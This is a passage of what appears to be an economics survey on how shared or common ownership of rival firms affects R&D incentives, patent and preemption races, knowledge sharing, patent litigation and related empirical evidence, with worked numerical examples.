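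B has no reason to start again. A has raised its spending until another dollar would only just pay for itself. In the case where A fails, B's first dollar would do as well as A's next one, because at a constant hazard rate both remove the same fraction of the remaining risk that nobody succeeds. So B's decision depends on the case where A succeeds, and in that case B's success does more harm than good.

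In this example, one firm stops doing research when κ is between about 0.11 and 0.80. When κ crosses the lower boundary, total research does not change, because A doubles its spending as B's falls to zero. The chance that at least one firm succeeds stays at 61%, compared with 63% under separate owners, since under a constant hazard rate it depends only on total spending. But the chance of having two sellers falls from 14% to zero. Customers would have paid $17 with two sellers, but they pay $85 with one.

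Expected profits rise by about $9.5 million, while expected consumer surplus falls by about $10 million, from $14.6 million to $4.6 million. Total surplus falls by only $0.5 million, so a regulator looking at total surplus or research budgets would see little wrong. Raising κ further has no effect until it reaches 0.80, when two sellers would earn enough for both firms to do research again. Profits then drop and total surplus rises.

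The outcome requires fierce competition between sellers. It never arises when the firms choose quantities, and in the Hotelling model it arises only when the products are so similar that a customer would give up less than about $26 of the $100 by taking the one at the far end. It also doesn't arise under a merger in this model, where the merged firm divides its spending equally between the two laboratories. That result depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2026), in *Mergers and R&D Investment*, cite work by Denicolò and Polo in which a merged firm puts all its spending into one laboratory to avoid paying for the same discovery twice.

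The model does not determine which firm stops. It also makes a strong assumption about that firm's managers, who must give up their only chance of a product for the sake of a rival's profits, even though any of their shareholders with no stake in the rival would lose. An owner like SoftBank could plausibly bring this about, but a few index funds probably could not. The predicted effect, a terminated drug project, is at least easier to observe than a slightly smaller research budget.

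### Whether spillovers are necessary

In the basic cost-cutting model of López and Vives, shared ownership raises research only if spillovers exceed a threshold. In Stenbacka and Van Moer's model, shared ownership can raise research even though firms learn nothing from each other. When firms hold back output, a cost reduction is worth less to them, but a new product is worth more if both succeed, because two sellers then earn more. Without spillovers, however, the case for shared ownership depends on higher prices to finance the extra research.

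Bayona and López (2018), in *Silent financial interests and product innovation*, also assume no spillovers but reach a different result. In their model, two firms compete on price and spend money on research that always improves quality. When the firms hold equal stakes in each other, both have less incentive to improve their products, and consumer and total surplus fall. Both firms have something to sell whatever they spend, so research doesn't determine whether a firm enters the market, although it does in Stenbacka and Van Moer's model. Unequal stakes can raise both consumer and total surplus, because the firm with more invested in its rival does less research and more customers buy the rival's better product.

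Brito, Ribeiro and Vasconcelos (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, Endogenous Quality, and Welfare*, find a similar asymmetry, although quality costs nothing in their model. With separate owners, the weaker firm offers 57% of the best possible quality. This share rises to 62% if only the stronger firm puts a weight of 0.5 on its rival's profit, and drops to 22% if both firms do. Customers gain when only the stronger firm does so, but total surplus falls in both cases.

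Softer competition can also raise the reward for succeeding alone. Shelegia and Spiegel (2024), in *Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation*, consider two firms that sell an identical product at a unit cost of, say, $10 and try to find a way to make it at no cost. If both succeed, price competition eliminates their profits, however much of each other they own. If only A succeeds and B has no stake in A, A can charge up to $10 before B undercuts it. If B owns 20% of A, A can charge up to $12.50, which raises the reward for succeeding alone by a quarter. Below that price, B earns more from its fifth of A's revenue than it would by undercutting A, and at $12.50 either would earn it $2.50 per unit.

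But each firm now also has a reason to do less research, because it holds a stake in the other and its own success would spoil the other's chance of winning alone. In an earlier draft, *Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation*, Shelegia and Spiegel (2023) prove that a slight increase in one firm's stake, starting from small, equal stakes, raises total research because the higher prize matters more at first. Once the stakes are large enough for a lone innovator to charge the full monopoly price, further increases lower total research. More research does not always help customers in this setting, since they can pay more when only one firm succeeds than when both fail.

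Stenbacka and Van Moer's result is less secure when firms already sell a product. In their published version, an existing technology raises the threshold that shared ownership must pass before it stimulates research. Moraga-González and Motchenkova show that if a firm that fails still earns a profit, the direction of a full merger's effect can depend on how likely the firms were to succeed before they merged. In the simpler model, that probability affects only the size of the effect. The simple condition on R therefore suits a contest for a first product, such as a treatment for a disease that has none, better than a contest to replace products that both firms already sell.

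Adding spillovers would not necessarily strengthen the case for shared ownership either. If the firms shared what they learned during the research, each would be more likely to succeed. But if a firm that failed could copy the finished product, the same amount of research would be no more likely to yield a product. Copying would only add a second seller to the market, the outcome shared owners have most reason to avoid when φ is low.

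## Races to be first

In the models so far, firms gain nothing by being first, but in practice they often do. In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery takes the prize, and spending more raises a firm's chance of being first. In a preemption race, the product already works and firms choose when to enter the market, and entering early can deny a rival the lead. Adding shared owners to a standard patent race slows it down. But *The dynamics of preemptive and follower investments with overlapping ownership* (Zormpas and Ruble, 2021) finds that in a preemption race, shared owners usually make the first firm enter sooner.

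### A patent race with shared owners

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) models a race in which each firm buys a discovery rate, h, by paying for all its research at the start. A firm with a rate of 0.5 a year would wait two years on average if it worked alone. When two firms work independently, their rates add up. The first to succeed receives a prize, V, and the other gets nothing. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, instead have each firm pay a running cost until someone makes the discovery, which suits a laboratory whose main expense is salaries.

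Neither paper's model includes shared owners, but κ can easily be added to Lee and Wilde's. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result.

Firms i and j research at rates hᵢ and hⱼ, and a rate of h costs c(h) a year. While the race lasts, firm i expects to gain Vhᵢ − c(hᵢ) a year. The chance that the race is still going at time t is e^(−(hᵢ + hⱼ)t). Adding up the expected gains over time, with a discount rate of r, gives the value of firm i:

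(Vhᵢ − c(hᵢ)) / (r + hᵢ + hⱼ).

Managers who give weight κ to the rival's value maximise

[Vhᵢ − c(hᵢ) + κ(Vhⱼ − c(hⱼ))] / (r + hᵢ + hⱼ).

At the best hᵢ, a little more speed makes no difference to this total. Setting its derivative to zero gives

(V − c′(hᵢ))(r + hᵢ + hⱼ) = Vhᵢ − c(hᵢ) + κ(Vhⱼ − c(hⱼ)),

where c′ is the cost of one more unit of speed. Identical firms choose the same h, so this becomes

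V(r + (1 − κ)h) + (1 + κ)c(h) = c′(h)(r + 2h).

The left-hand side contains three gains from speed. The first, Vr, is the gain from receiving the prize sooner. The second, V(1 − κ)h, is the gain from winning a prize that the rival would otherwise have won. The third, (1 + κ)c(h), is the saving on research spending, which both firms stop when the race ends.

A fund with equal stakes in both firms gains from an earlier discovery but collects the same amount whichever firm wins, so the second reward shrinks as κ rises and disappears at κ = 1. The third reward grows, because a firm with shared owners also takes its rival's research costs into account. But the fall in the second reward is larger than the rise in the third whenever Vh exceeds c(h), that is, whenever the research is worth doing, so shared ownership always slows the race in this model.

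Suppose the prize is $1 billion, the discount rate is 5%, and a firm that wants a discovery rate of h spends (h²/2) billion dollars a year.

| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate per firm (h) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Expected wait for the discovery (years) | 0.73 | 1.11 | 2.50 |
| Expected research spending by both firms ($ million) | 341 | 225 | 100 |
| Value of each firm at the start ($ million) | 318 | 367 | 400 |

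The slowdown is large because separately owned firms hurry mainly to beat each other. At κ = 0, about 93% of the reward from the prize comes from the chance to take it from the rival, and only 7% from having it sooner.

Loury concluded that competing firms invest more than is best for society, but he assumed that the prize equals the discovery's whole social value. If customers also benefit, the faster race may be better. In this example, a discovery worth about $10 billion to society would justify the pace that separate owners choose, and one worth $4.5 billion would justify the pace at κ = 0.5.

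When firms pay for research affects the size of the slowdown but not its direction. If each firm pays h²/2 once at the start, as in Loury's version, the expected wait for the discovery is 1.0 years at κ = 0, 1.3 years at κ = 0.5 and 2.3 years at κ = 1. As rivals join, each firm invests less in Loury's version, although the discovery still comes sooner, whereas each firm invests more in Lee and Wilde's.

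That second result does not hold when κ = 1. When the number of firms in the example rises from two to five, a separately owned firm raises its discovery rate from 0.68 to 0.89. A firm with κ = 1 lowers its rate from 0.20 to 0.13, because the five laboratories divide the work. The expected wait for a discovery is then 0.22 years under separate ownership and 1.5 years at κ = 1, so ownership matters more in the larger race. These figures assume that every competitor has the same shared owners; an independent rival would keep racing.

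### Head starts

Both models are "memoryless", as Doraszelski (2003) points out, meaning that what firms have learned from past research does not affect how hard they work now. In these models, a firm that has searched for five years is no closer to success than one that has just started.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's chance of success depends on how long it has been doing research, so a race can be decided long before the discovery. If two firms would both lose money by racing all the way to a discovery, an arbitrarily small head start is enough to keep the follower out. Shared owners could hardly slow such a race, because only one firm would be doing research.

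Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that close races are more intense. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), paired players chose no, low or high research effort each round until one reached a target. Average effort was highest when the players were level and lowest among players who were behind. An earlier experiment by Zizzo, cited in that paper, found that leaders did not invest more than followers. Neither experiment gave players a stake in their opponents. Still, if tied firms put in the most effort, there is the most racing for a positive κ to reduce when firms are close.

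In *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions*, Konrad also considers one-way ownership, where one firm owns part of a rival, in a contest that the highest spender always wins. If the strongest firm owns a large share of the second strongest, it may stay out of the contest, and the prize may go to a firm that would gain less from it. Recent models of AI races, including those in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), add the risk of a disaster that would hurt every competitor.

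### When the second firm can still enter

In Zormpas and Ruble's model, two firms can each pay a fixed cost to enter a new market, which tends to grow over time. Neither has to discover anything to enter. The first to enter has a monopoly until the second follows, and then they share the market indefinitely. Each firm puts weight κ on the other's value.

In an example without uncertainty, entry costs $100 million, the market grows by 10% a year and the discount rate is 20%. Let m be the annual profit that a monopolist could earn at the market's current size. At time zero, m is $10 million, just enough for a permanent monopolist to recover its investment. Each of two competing sellers earns φm, with φ = 4/9 as in the earlier case of quantity competition. Suppose for now that shared owners influence when firms enter but not how much they sell.

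The reasoning starts with the second firm's decision, because the first firm has to anticipate it. Entry is worth φm − κ(1 − φ)m a year to the second firm, the same expression as for a second success in Stenbacka and Van Moer's model. The firm enters once this perceived gain covers a year's interest on the investment, $20 million. That happens when m reaches $45 million with separate owners and $120 million at κ = 0.5.

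If κ is at least φ/(1 − φ), which is 0.8 here, the perceived gain is never positive and the second firm stays out for good. Zormpas and Ruble call this deterrence, although the incumbent does nothing to discourage entry and the second firm stays out because it has too large an interest in the monopoly that its entry would end.

A merged firm would wait to enter until m was $20 million. But if firm A planned to enter then, firm B could enter slightly earlier and take the monopoly, so A would have to plan to enter even earlier. The planned dates keep moving earlier until entering first is worth no more than entering second.

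After the second firm enters, both earn the same. The leader's advantage is therefore its monopoly profit up to that date, minus the cost of paying for entry earlier. If m_F is the market size at which the second firm enters, a firm values leading rather than following, in millions of dollars, at

(1 − κ) × [10m − 100 − (m/m_F)²(10m_F − 100)].

The factor 1 − κ is there because whatever one firm gains by leading, the other loses. Setting the expression to zero gives the market size at which the first firm enters:

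m_P = 10m_F / (m_F − 10).

The factor 1 − κ has dropped out, so shared ownership makes leading less valuable but doesn't directly change the point at which leading becomes better than following. κ affects the first firm only through m_F. When the second firm waits longer, the monopoly lasts longer, and both firms are willing to enter a smaller market to get it.

| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.25 | κ = 0.5 | κ from 0.8 to just below 1 | κ = 1 |
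|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm enters (year) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Second firm enters (year) | 15.0 | 18.8 | 24.8 | never | never |
| Value of each firm ($ million) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Consumer surplus ($ million) | 47.5 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Total surplus ($ million) | 57.4 | 57.2 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The firms lose from greater shared ownership until κ reaches 1, because the race uses up everything they would gain from a longer monopoly. At κ = 0.8, the winner enters as soon as it can break even, so it makes no profit. Customers gain a little in this example, because having the product sooner is worth more to them than having a second seller. In López and Vives's cost-cutting model, however, profits always rise with κ.

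At κ = 1 the firms no longer care which of them leads, and they wait for the date a merged firm would choose. This abrupt change in timing makes the result fragile at high κ. At κ = 0.99, a firm would value being first into a $15 million market at only $0.5 million. Both firms in the model still rush in at break-even, but even a slight ability to coordinate would stop them.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, show that two firms can both adopt late, at the same time, in equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. Zormpas and Ruble's model excludes this outcome because its firms earn nothing before they enter. Firms that already sell a profitable older product might delay together in this way. Fudenberg and Tirole also show that the threat of preemption makes leading and following equally valuable in a race between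 two firms, but that this need not hold with three or more.

### When owners also soften competition

If κ also leads the two sellers to produce less, φ rises and the second firm has more reason to enter. Zormpas and Ruble prove that, under quantity competition with constant unit costs and standard demand curves, this added incentive never outweighs the second firm's reluctance to hurt the incumbent. Shared ownership still delays the second entrant and brings the first one forward, but by less. In the example, at κ = 0.5, the second firm now enters when m is $85 million instead of $120 million, and the first enters when m is $11.3 million instead of $10.9 million.

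The firms can now gain slightly from some shared ownership. Each firm's value rises from $4.9 million to a peak of $5.2 million at a κ of about 0.17. Customers lose because the two sellers charge more once both are in the market. Consumer surplus falls from $47.5 million under separate ownership to $45.9 million at κ = 0.5.

Price competition between similar products can reverse the effect on timing. Zormpas and Ruble find that for product similarity up to 0.78, more shared ownership delays the second firm's entry at every κ. Between 0.78 and 0.86, there is a range of κ over which it makes the second firm enter earlier, which makes the first firm less eager. Above 0.86, the second firm stays out over a middle range of κ but enters at lower and higher levels. Shared owners want a second seller only if it competes gently enough, which is also why Stenbacka and Van Moer's second laboratory stopped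 its research over a middle range.

### Uncertain markets

In Zormpas and Ruble's model, the market's growth varies randomly around a trend. Investment is hard to reverse, so waiting has value because it can save the firm from paying to enter a market that then shrinks.

If the trend is g and the volatility σ, the effect of uncertainty works through a number b, the root above 1 of

½σ²b(b − 1) + gb = r.

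A monopolist waits until the market is b/(b − 1) times its break-even size. Without uncertainty, b is r/g, which is 2 in the example. With a volatility of 20% a year, b falls to 1.74, and the monopolist waits for a market 2.35 times the break-even size instead of twice. More uncertainty also delays both firms in the race. At κ = 0.5, with owners influencing only entry, the first firm now enters when m is $11.7 million instead of $10.9 million, and the second at $141 million instead of $120 million.

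Volatility usually makes an option to invest more valuable, but here it can reduce the value of the second firm. That firm already waits longer to invest than its own profits would justify, and volatility makes it wait even longer. Where shared ownership raises prices moderately, volatility also increases the κ that firms would choose for themselves.

The best outcome for society moves in the opposite direction. In a calm market, firms have little reason to wait for more information, so the benefit of getting a product earlier can outweigh the harm from a competitor arriving later and from weaker competition. In a volatile market, firms that rush give up the valuable option of waiting to learn more.

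Zormpas and Ruble calculate total surplus for quantity competition with linear demand, a growth trend of 1% and a discount rate of 7%. When owners also influence output and volatility is 5%, total surplus rises with κ until just below 1. By their formulas, it is then just under 3% higher than under separate ownership, but at κ = 1 it is 40% lower. At 12.5% volatility the best κ is between zero and 1, and at 20% it is zero. The possible benefit is therefore small, and to achieve it a regulator would need to know the market's volatility and keep κ from reaching 1.

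Uncertainty can also change the outcome of a patent race. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studies two firms that can start competing research projects while the value of the patent fluctuates. In some cases, both hold back for fear of setting off a race and start later than they would if they fully cooperated. Weeds compares only independent and fully cooperating firms, so the result doesn't show what a κ of 0.2 or 0.5 would do.

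### Why the two races give opposite results

The most important difference is that the loser of the preemption race can still enter later, while the loser of the patent race has no further decision to make. In the patent race, κ can therefore affect only the effort that firms put into winning. In the preemption race, shared ownership leads the loser to delay entry, and firms that expect this delay find the lead more attractive.

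In Zormpas and Ruble's model, κ affects entry dates only because firms take each other's profits into account after one of them has entered. If they did so only at that stage, the dates below κ = 1 would be the same as in the table. If they did so only while racing, κ would have no effect on either date, because it would only rescale the value of leading.

The first stage matters in the patent race because each further increase in the discovery rate costs more than the last. A firm with less interest in beating its rival therefore chooses a lower rate. In the preemption race, a firm can only enter or wait, and one with a weaker preference for leading still enters on the same date.

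Allowing the loser to benefit can make shared ownership speed up a patent race too, but by a different route. Suppose that when one firm makes the discovery and receives V, the other receives L, perhaps by copying part of it. The condition for each firm's research becomes

r(V + κL) + (1 − κ)(V − L)h + (1 + κ)c(h) = c′(h)(r + 2h).

The reward for beating the rival now depends on V − L, the difference between winning and losing. κ also adds the loser's gain to the reward for an early discovery. With the winner's prize still at $1 billion, the expected waits in years are:

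| Loser receives | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 1.11 | 2.50 |
| $500 million | 1.29 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| $900 million | 2.50 | 2.08 | 1.76 |

The effect of common ownership on R&D changes direction when the loser receives about 73% of what the winner does. Above that level, separately owned firms rely too much on each other to do the research, and shared owners correct this, as they do when spillovers are large in the cost-cutting model. Letting firms exchange results during the race would change the model further, because it would affect the discovery rates themselves.

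When the loser of a race benefits automatically, κ makes a firm value its rival's gain, but when the loser has to decide whether to enter, κ leads it to give up part of that gain.

Ownership matters more when the prize is larger. When the prize V rises tenfold in the original patent race, separately owned firms raise their discovery rate 9.8 times, but firms with κ = 1 raise theirs only 3.4 times. The incentive to beat rivals grows almost in proportion to the prize, while the benefit of getting the prize sooner justifies a much smaller increase in effort.

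Shared ownership could also enlarge the prize by delaying the winner's later competitors. To keep the patent race at its original speed, the prize would have to be 20% larger at κ = 0.25 and 57% larger at κ = 0.5. In the preemption example, a κ of 0.5 raises monopoly profits by only 25% for a firm that enters in year 2.5. The two models are too different for an exact comparison, but these figures suggest that a longer monopoly may not be enough to reverse the slowdown where faster R&D is expensive.

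Early entry is also worth less to customers if the first firm builds little. In *Investment timing and capacity choice with overlapping ownership* (Ruble and Zormpas, 2022), firms choose how much capacity to install. The second firm reacts as if the leader's capacity were 1 + κ times its actual size. If the leader has built 40% of the capacity that would drive the price to zero, a second firm with κ = 0.5 waits for demand 50% higher than a separately owned firm would, and then builds a third less. The leader still enters earlier, but *Strategic capacity investment with common ownership or cross holdings* (2022), an account of the same project, reports that the leader also installs less capacity.

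*Strategic capacity investment with common ownership* (De Giovanni, Ruble and Zormpas, 2025), the project's latest version, finds that at high levels of common ownership the winner of the race leaves the market to the second entrant, a "follower monopoly". In the paper's numerical analysis, common ownership generally harms consumers and reduces total welfare.

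## Sharing knowledge between commonly owned firms

In the cost-cutting model, whether shared ownership raises research depends on the spillover β, which firms cannot control. Real firms can increase spillovers by licensing patents, publishing results or building a laboratory with a competitor, and reduce them by suing, keeping secrets or forbidding their engineers to talk. Pooling is the deliberate sharing of knowledge, patents, staff or equipment between firms that remain separate. An owner of two rivals gains whenever pooling helps one by more than it hurts the other, so shared owners may try to raise β as well as respond to it.

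### Research joint ventures

In a research joint venture, competitors do research together but sell separately. The theory goes back to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) and Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992). The partners can share their results, which raises the spillover parameter β to 1, coordinate their research budgets to maximise joint profit, or do both.

The table shows the results of each combination for two firms that sell identical products and can see each other's research. As in the earlier examples, γ = 10 and A − c = $100. Without a venture, β is 0.2.

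| Per firm | No venture | Coordinate budgets only | Share results only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own research, x (dollars off unit cost) | 4.20 | 2.75 | 2.33 | 4.88 |
| Total fall in unit cost ($) | 5.04 | 3.31 | 4.65 | 9.76 |
| Research spending ($) | 88 | 38 | 27 | 119 |
| Profit ($) | 1,138 | 1,148 | 1,190 | 1,220 |

Coordinating budgets alone slows research here, because the partners no longer spend money to take each other's customers. Coordination would speed research up if the spillover were above 0.5, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin showed. If the firms only share results, each cuts its own research by nearly half because its rival will get everything it discovers, and unit cost falls by less than it would have without a venture. When the firms do both, the fall in unit cost almost doubles, and customers pay about $3 less.

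All three arrangements raise profits, including the two that slow progress, so firms' eagerness to form a venture is poor evidence that the venture helps research. A positive κ partly coordinates budgets, because each firm then counts its rival's savings when it decides what to spend, but it doesn't make firms share their results.

Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, study a different benefit that doesn't require spillovers. In their model, only one of many possible approaches works, nobody knows which one, and some cost more to try than others. Suppose there are ten equally promising approaches, costing $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. If two separate firms each try the six cheapest, they spend $42 million in total and have a 60% chance of finding the one that works. By not duplicating work, a joint venture could try the eight cheapest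 for $36 million and have an 80% chance.

Whether the venture would try eight approaches depends on how fiercely the partners compete and how expensive it is to borrow. If their products differ enough for competition to be mild, a success that both can use adds a lot to joint profit, and the venture searches more widely than the firms would alone. If competition is fierce, much of the reward for innovating comes from getting ahead of the other firm, which a venture rules out, so the partners would rather keep the money they save by not duplicating research. Brunner and colleagues find that a venture can still widen the search if borrowing is expensive, because ending the duplication frees money for approaches that neither firm could otherwise afford. They also find that a venture can be profitable even if it reduces the chance of innovation.

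### Giving results to a rival

A venture needs a contract, but a firm with shared owners might give its results away without one. Zhang, Qi and Li (2025) report in *Disclosure of R&D Knowledge with Cross-Ownership in a Mixed Duopoly* that two private rivals disclose everything when they hold stakes in each other and nothing when neither owns part of the other.

In the cost-cutting model, a token stake is not enough. Suppose firm A has a small discovery that would also lower firm B's unit cost, and the two firms are the same size. If A gives it away, it counts B's savings at weight κ. But B then produces more, which lowers the price A can charge. Working through the output conditions, A gains from disclosure only if

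κ > 2a(1 − κ²) / (4 − a²(1 + κ)²).

The κ needed to satisfy this condition is about 0.10 when product similarity a is 0.2, 0.26 when a is 0.5, and 0.48 when a is 0.8. When products are identical, no κ below 1 is enough. Shared owners therefore affect free disclosure least between the closest competitors.

An exchange of discoveries is easier to arrange than a one-way transfer. If A and B swap discoveries of equal value, both earn more, even if neither puts any weight on the other's profit (κ = 0). Each would earn more by taking the other's discovery and giving nothing back, but a contract can prevent that if the firms can describe in advance what they'll exchange. Shared owners can help most when the firms can't describe it in advance.

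### Patents and lawsuits

Patents can discourage R&D when technologies build on each other. Suppose firm B spends $50 million on a product and then learns that it infringes firm A's patent. B can't sell the product without a licence and can't get its $50 million back, so A can demand much of the revenue. This is called hold-up, and a firm that expects it may never start the project. B could ask for a licence first, but it may not yet know which patents it will need, and asking would reveal its plans.

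Shared ownership weakens A's interest in a high fee, because the fee is B's loss. Suppose A expects to win $10 million by suing B, and each side would spend $3 million on lawyers. If A's managers put no weight on B's profits (κ = 0), A sues and gains $7 million, but a fund with equal stakes in both firms loses its part of the $6 million in legal costs. The lawsuit stops being worthwhile to A's managers when κ reaches 0.54.

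Passive owners are also better placed to intervene in lawsuits between their companies than in most research decisions. Lawsuits are public, and an investor needs no scientific knowledge to see that both companies are spending money on them. An executive of TIAA-CREF, an American pension manager, said the fund had pressed both sides to settle faster in Pennzoil's case against Texaco and Apple's against Microsoft because it owned shares in all four companies.

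Chiao, Qiu and Wang (2020), in *Corporate innovation in a world of common ownership*, find that firms that share owners with others in their industry are less likely to get involved in patent litigation, and that lawsuits between co-owned firms end sooner. Less litigation doesn't necessarily mean that firms share knowledge, because two firms can settle either by licensing the patent or by agreeing that one of them will stay out of the market. They also find that common ownership is associated with lower R&D spending and fewer patents.

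In *Does shareholder overlap alleviate patent holdup?*, Geng, Hau and colleagues (2025) study hold-up more directly. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, and they used these citations to identify who could hold up whom. Citations are informative about this because, among listed US firms in the same industry, pairs with a citation link were about 16 times as likely to end up in a patent lawsuit as pairs without one. For each citing firm, they measured how far its institutional investors also owned the firms it cited, adding up the smaller of each investor's two stakes. If one investor holds 3% of the citing firm and 2% of the cited firm, and another holds 5% and 6%, the overlap is 2% + 5% = 7%. They left out exchange-traded funds, which may have little interest in settling disputes.

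The sample covers 3,487 firms from 1991 to 2017. An increase of one standard deviation in overlap (6.4 percentage points) is associated with 5.5% more R&D spending, around 30% more patents and about 50% more later citations. Geng and colleagues report the citation increase as 10.55% because they express it as a percentage of the average logarithm of citations.

These are large effects for a small change in ownership, and some of the association surely comes from the kind of firm that institutions invest in. The coefficient on R&D spending falls from 12.8 to 0.9 once the regression compares each firm with itself over time and controls for size and other traits. The patent and citation estimates use a weaker adjustment for permanent differences between firms, based on each firm's citations before 1991. About three-quarters of the cited patents belonged to private companies, whose shareholders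 are not in the data.

The strongest reason to believe that hold-up matters is a placebo test by Geng and colleagues. They replaced each cited firm with a similar one that the patent did not cite, matching first on industry and size and then on technology. Ownership overlap with these similar firms had no detectable relation to patents or citations. If investors had just been buying promising firms in promising fields, the similar firms should have shown much the same pattern as the cited ones. The association between overlap and citations was also 70% stronger in computers and electronics, where one product may need many patents, than in pharmaceuticals, where a drug is often based on a single new substance.

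The analysis of lawsuits compared 846 pairs of litigants with 1,536 similar pairs that had not gone to court. One standard deviation more ownership overlap lowered the probability of a lawsuit by 12 percentage points, but over a third of the pairs in this sample were litigants by design. Among all same-industry pairs with a citation link, the probability was only 0.17%, so a typical pair saves very little in legal costs. Any large benefit would have to come from projects that firms start because they no longer fear hold-up.

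The two papers report conflicting results on R&D spending, but they measure different relationships. Chiao and colleagues look at shared owners within an industry, where business stealing is strong, while Geng and colleagues look at the owners of patents that a firm builds on. Research on suppliers and customers, which rarely compete with each other, fits this explanation. Chen (2021), in *Common Ownership along the Supply Chain and Supplier Innovations*, used mergers between financial institutions, which combine two portfolios for reasons that probably have little to do with any one supplier's research. After these mergers, the R&D intensity of affected suppliers rose about 2% more than that of comparable suppliers, and their patent applications rose about 9% more. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does common institutional ownership mitigate hold‐up problems along the supply chain?*,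 also use such mergers and find that suppliers do more research tailored to customers that share their investors.

This evidence does not show how common ownership affects the owners of the earlier patents. If they expect to collect less from the firms that build on their work, they have less reason to do the original research. The gain that Geng and colleagues find for follow-on inventors is therefore only part of the effect on innovation.

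### Venture portfolios and patent citations

Investors can also pass knowledge between the companies they own. A venture capital firm typically owns a large part of each startup, sits on its board and takes a share of the profits, so it has the access and the motive to introduce one company's engineers to another's. According to Antón and colleagues, most earlier work on such beneficial transfers looked at private companies. Lindsey (2008) found that companies that shared a venture investor were more likely to form alliances, and González-Uribe (2020) studied exchanges of innovation resources between companies in the same venture portfolio. Eldar and co-authors, as summarised by Geng and colleagues, find that common venture investors help startups grow by passing information between them and steering opportunities to the company best able to use them.

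Venture investors choose their companies and may pick startups that would have worked together anyway. These investors can also end a competing project instead of sharing its results.

For listed companies, the main evidence is that firms cite each other's patents more when they share institutional owners. In *Common Institutional Ownership and Diffusion of Innovation*, Kostovetsky and Manconi (2020) used two methods to test whether shared ownership is the cause. One uses the Russell 1000 index, which contains the largest listed US companies, and the Russell 2000, which contains the next 2,000. Companies just either side of the boundary are nearly the same size, but different funds track the two indexes. When a company switched index, it received more citations from companies in its new index.

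Later work has weakened this design. *Selection Bias or Treatment Effect?* (Wei and Young, 2024) shows that in the design's most common form, firms on the two sides of the boundary already differed in institutional ownership before the indexes changed. With an unbiased method, it finds no significant jump in institutional ownership. *Russell Index Reconstitutions, Institutional Investors, and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Glossner, 2024) finds a difference of at most two percentage points, and only for passive investors. If ownership hardly changes at the boundary, it is unlikely to explain a change in citations there.

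Kostovetsky and Manconi's other test uses mergers between financial institutions and gives similar results. It deserves more weight, since such a merger does put two portfolios under one manager. Even so, a citation shows only that an inventor, a lawyer or a patent examiner connected two patents, not that an investor passed the idea between the firms or that the citing firm learned anything it could not have read in the published patent.

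### The COVID-19 appeal

In Shekita's COVID-19 case, investors pressed drug companies in 2020 to work with rivals and not enforce patents, in effect asking them to raise β. Their influence is hard to separate from other pressures in the same direction, including those from governments and the firms' own scientists. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their vaccine partnership in March 2020, but they had worked together on influenza vaccines since 2018. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. In August 2022 it sued Pfizer and BioNTech over those patents, although the big index fund managers held shares in both Moderna and Pfizer.

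The investors' motive was also unusual. A fund that owned the whole market had far more to gain from reopening airlines, shops and hotels than from any vaccine maker's profits, so it would have wanted faster sharing even if that reduced the drug companies' combined profits. An owner with holdings in only one industry doesn't have this reason to favor sharing.

### Secrecy during a race

Vaccine makers were also racing, and a firm in a race has to decide whether to reveal its useful discoveries. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model two firms competing for a prize. Each can develop the product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Similarly, some vaccine makers used established viral vectors while others worked on mRNA. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and license it to its rival, or keep it secret.

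Licensing the new technology gets the product finished sooner, and the discoverer can charge for the licence. But the rival learns from the patent that it is behind. Its best response is then to stop looking for the new technology and go back to developing with the old one. Under secrecy, it would keep wasting time looking for something the other firm already has. Because the patent gives the rival a better alternative to buying a licence, the discoverer can't charge as much.

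Secrecy is risky because a rival may later patent the same technology. Some patent laws therefore include a prior-use defence, which lets a firm keep using a technology it discovered independently. Kim and Poggi find that firms hide their discoveries when this defence is strong and the prize is large.

Suppose that, on average, developing the product takes five years with the old technology and one year with the new one, which itself takes 2.86 years to find. Each firm spends $100 million a year, and the prior-use defence always works. Nobody would compete using the old technology for a prize below $500 million. The model's formulas imply that firms license every discovery if the prize is between $500 million and $1.9 billion, and keep at least some discoveries secret if it is larger. If they keep all of them secret, the expected wait for the product is 2.3 years, compared with 1.9 years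 if they license them all. If the prior-use defence worked no more than 57% of the time, firms would license at any prize above $500 million.

The firms in this model have no common owners, so the following result for common ownership is an inference from it. Suppose the discoverer gives weight κ to its rival's profit, while the rival behaves as before. With a $4 billion prize, secrecy is worth $78 million more to the discoverer than licensing, but it costs a rival without the technology $152 million. The discoverer therefore licenses if κ is above 78/152, or about 0.51.

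| Prize ($ billion) | 1.9 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ above which the discoverer licenses | 0 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

A higher κ favours disclosure, but as the prize grows, the κ required rises towards 1, which is equivalent to a full merger. Sharing saves the two firms about $74 million in running costs, regardless of the size of the prize. Its only other effect is on which firm gets the prize, and this matters more relative to the saving when the prize is larger. The model probably understates the case for sharing, because it assumes that nobody minds waiting for the prize. If the firms preferred to have it sooner, the benefit of sharing would also grow with the prize.

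### Competition law and leaks

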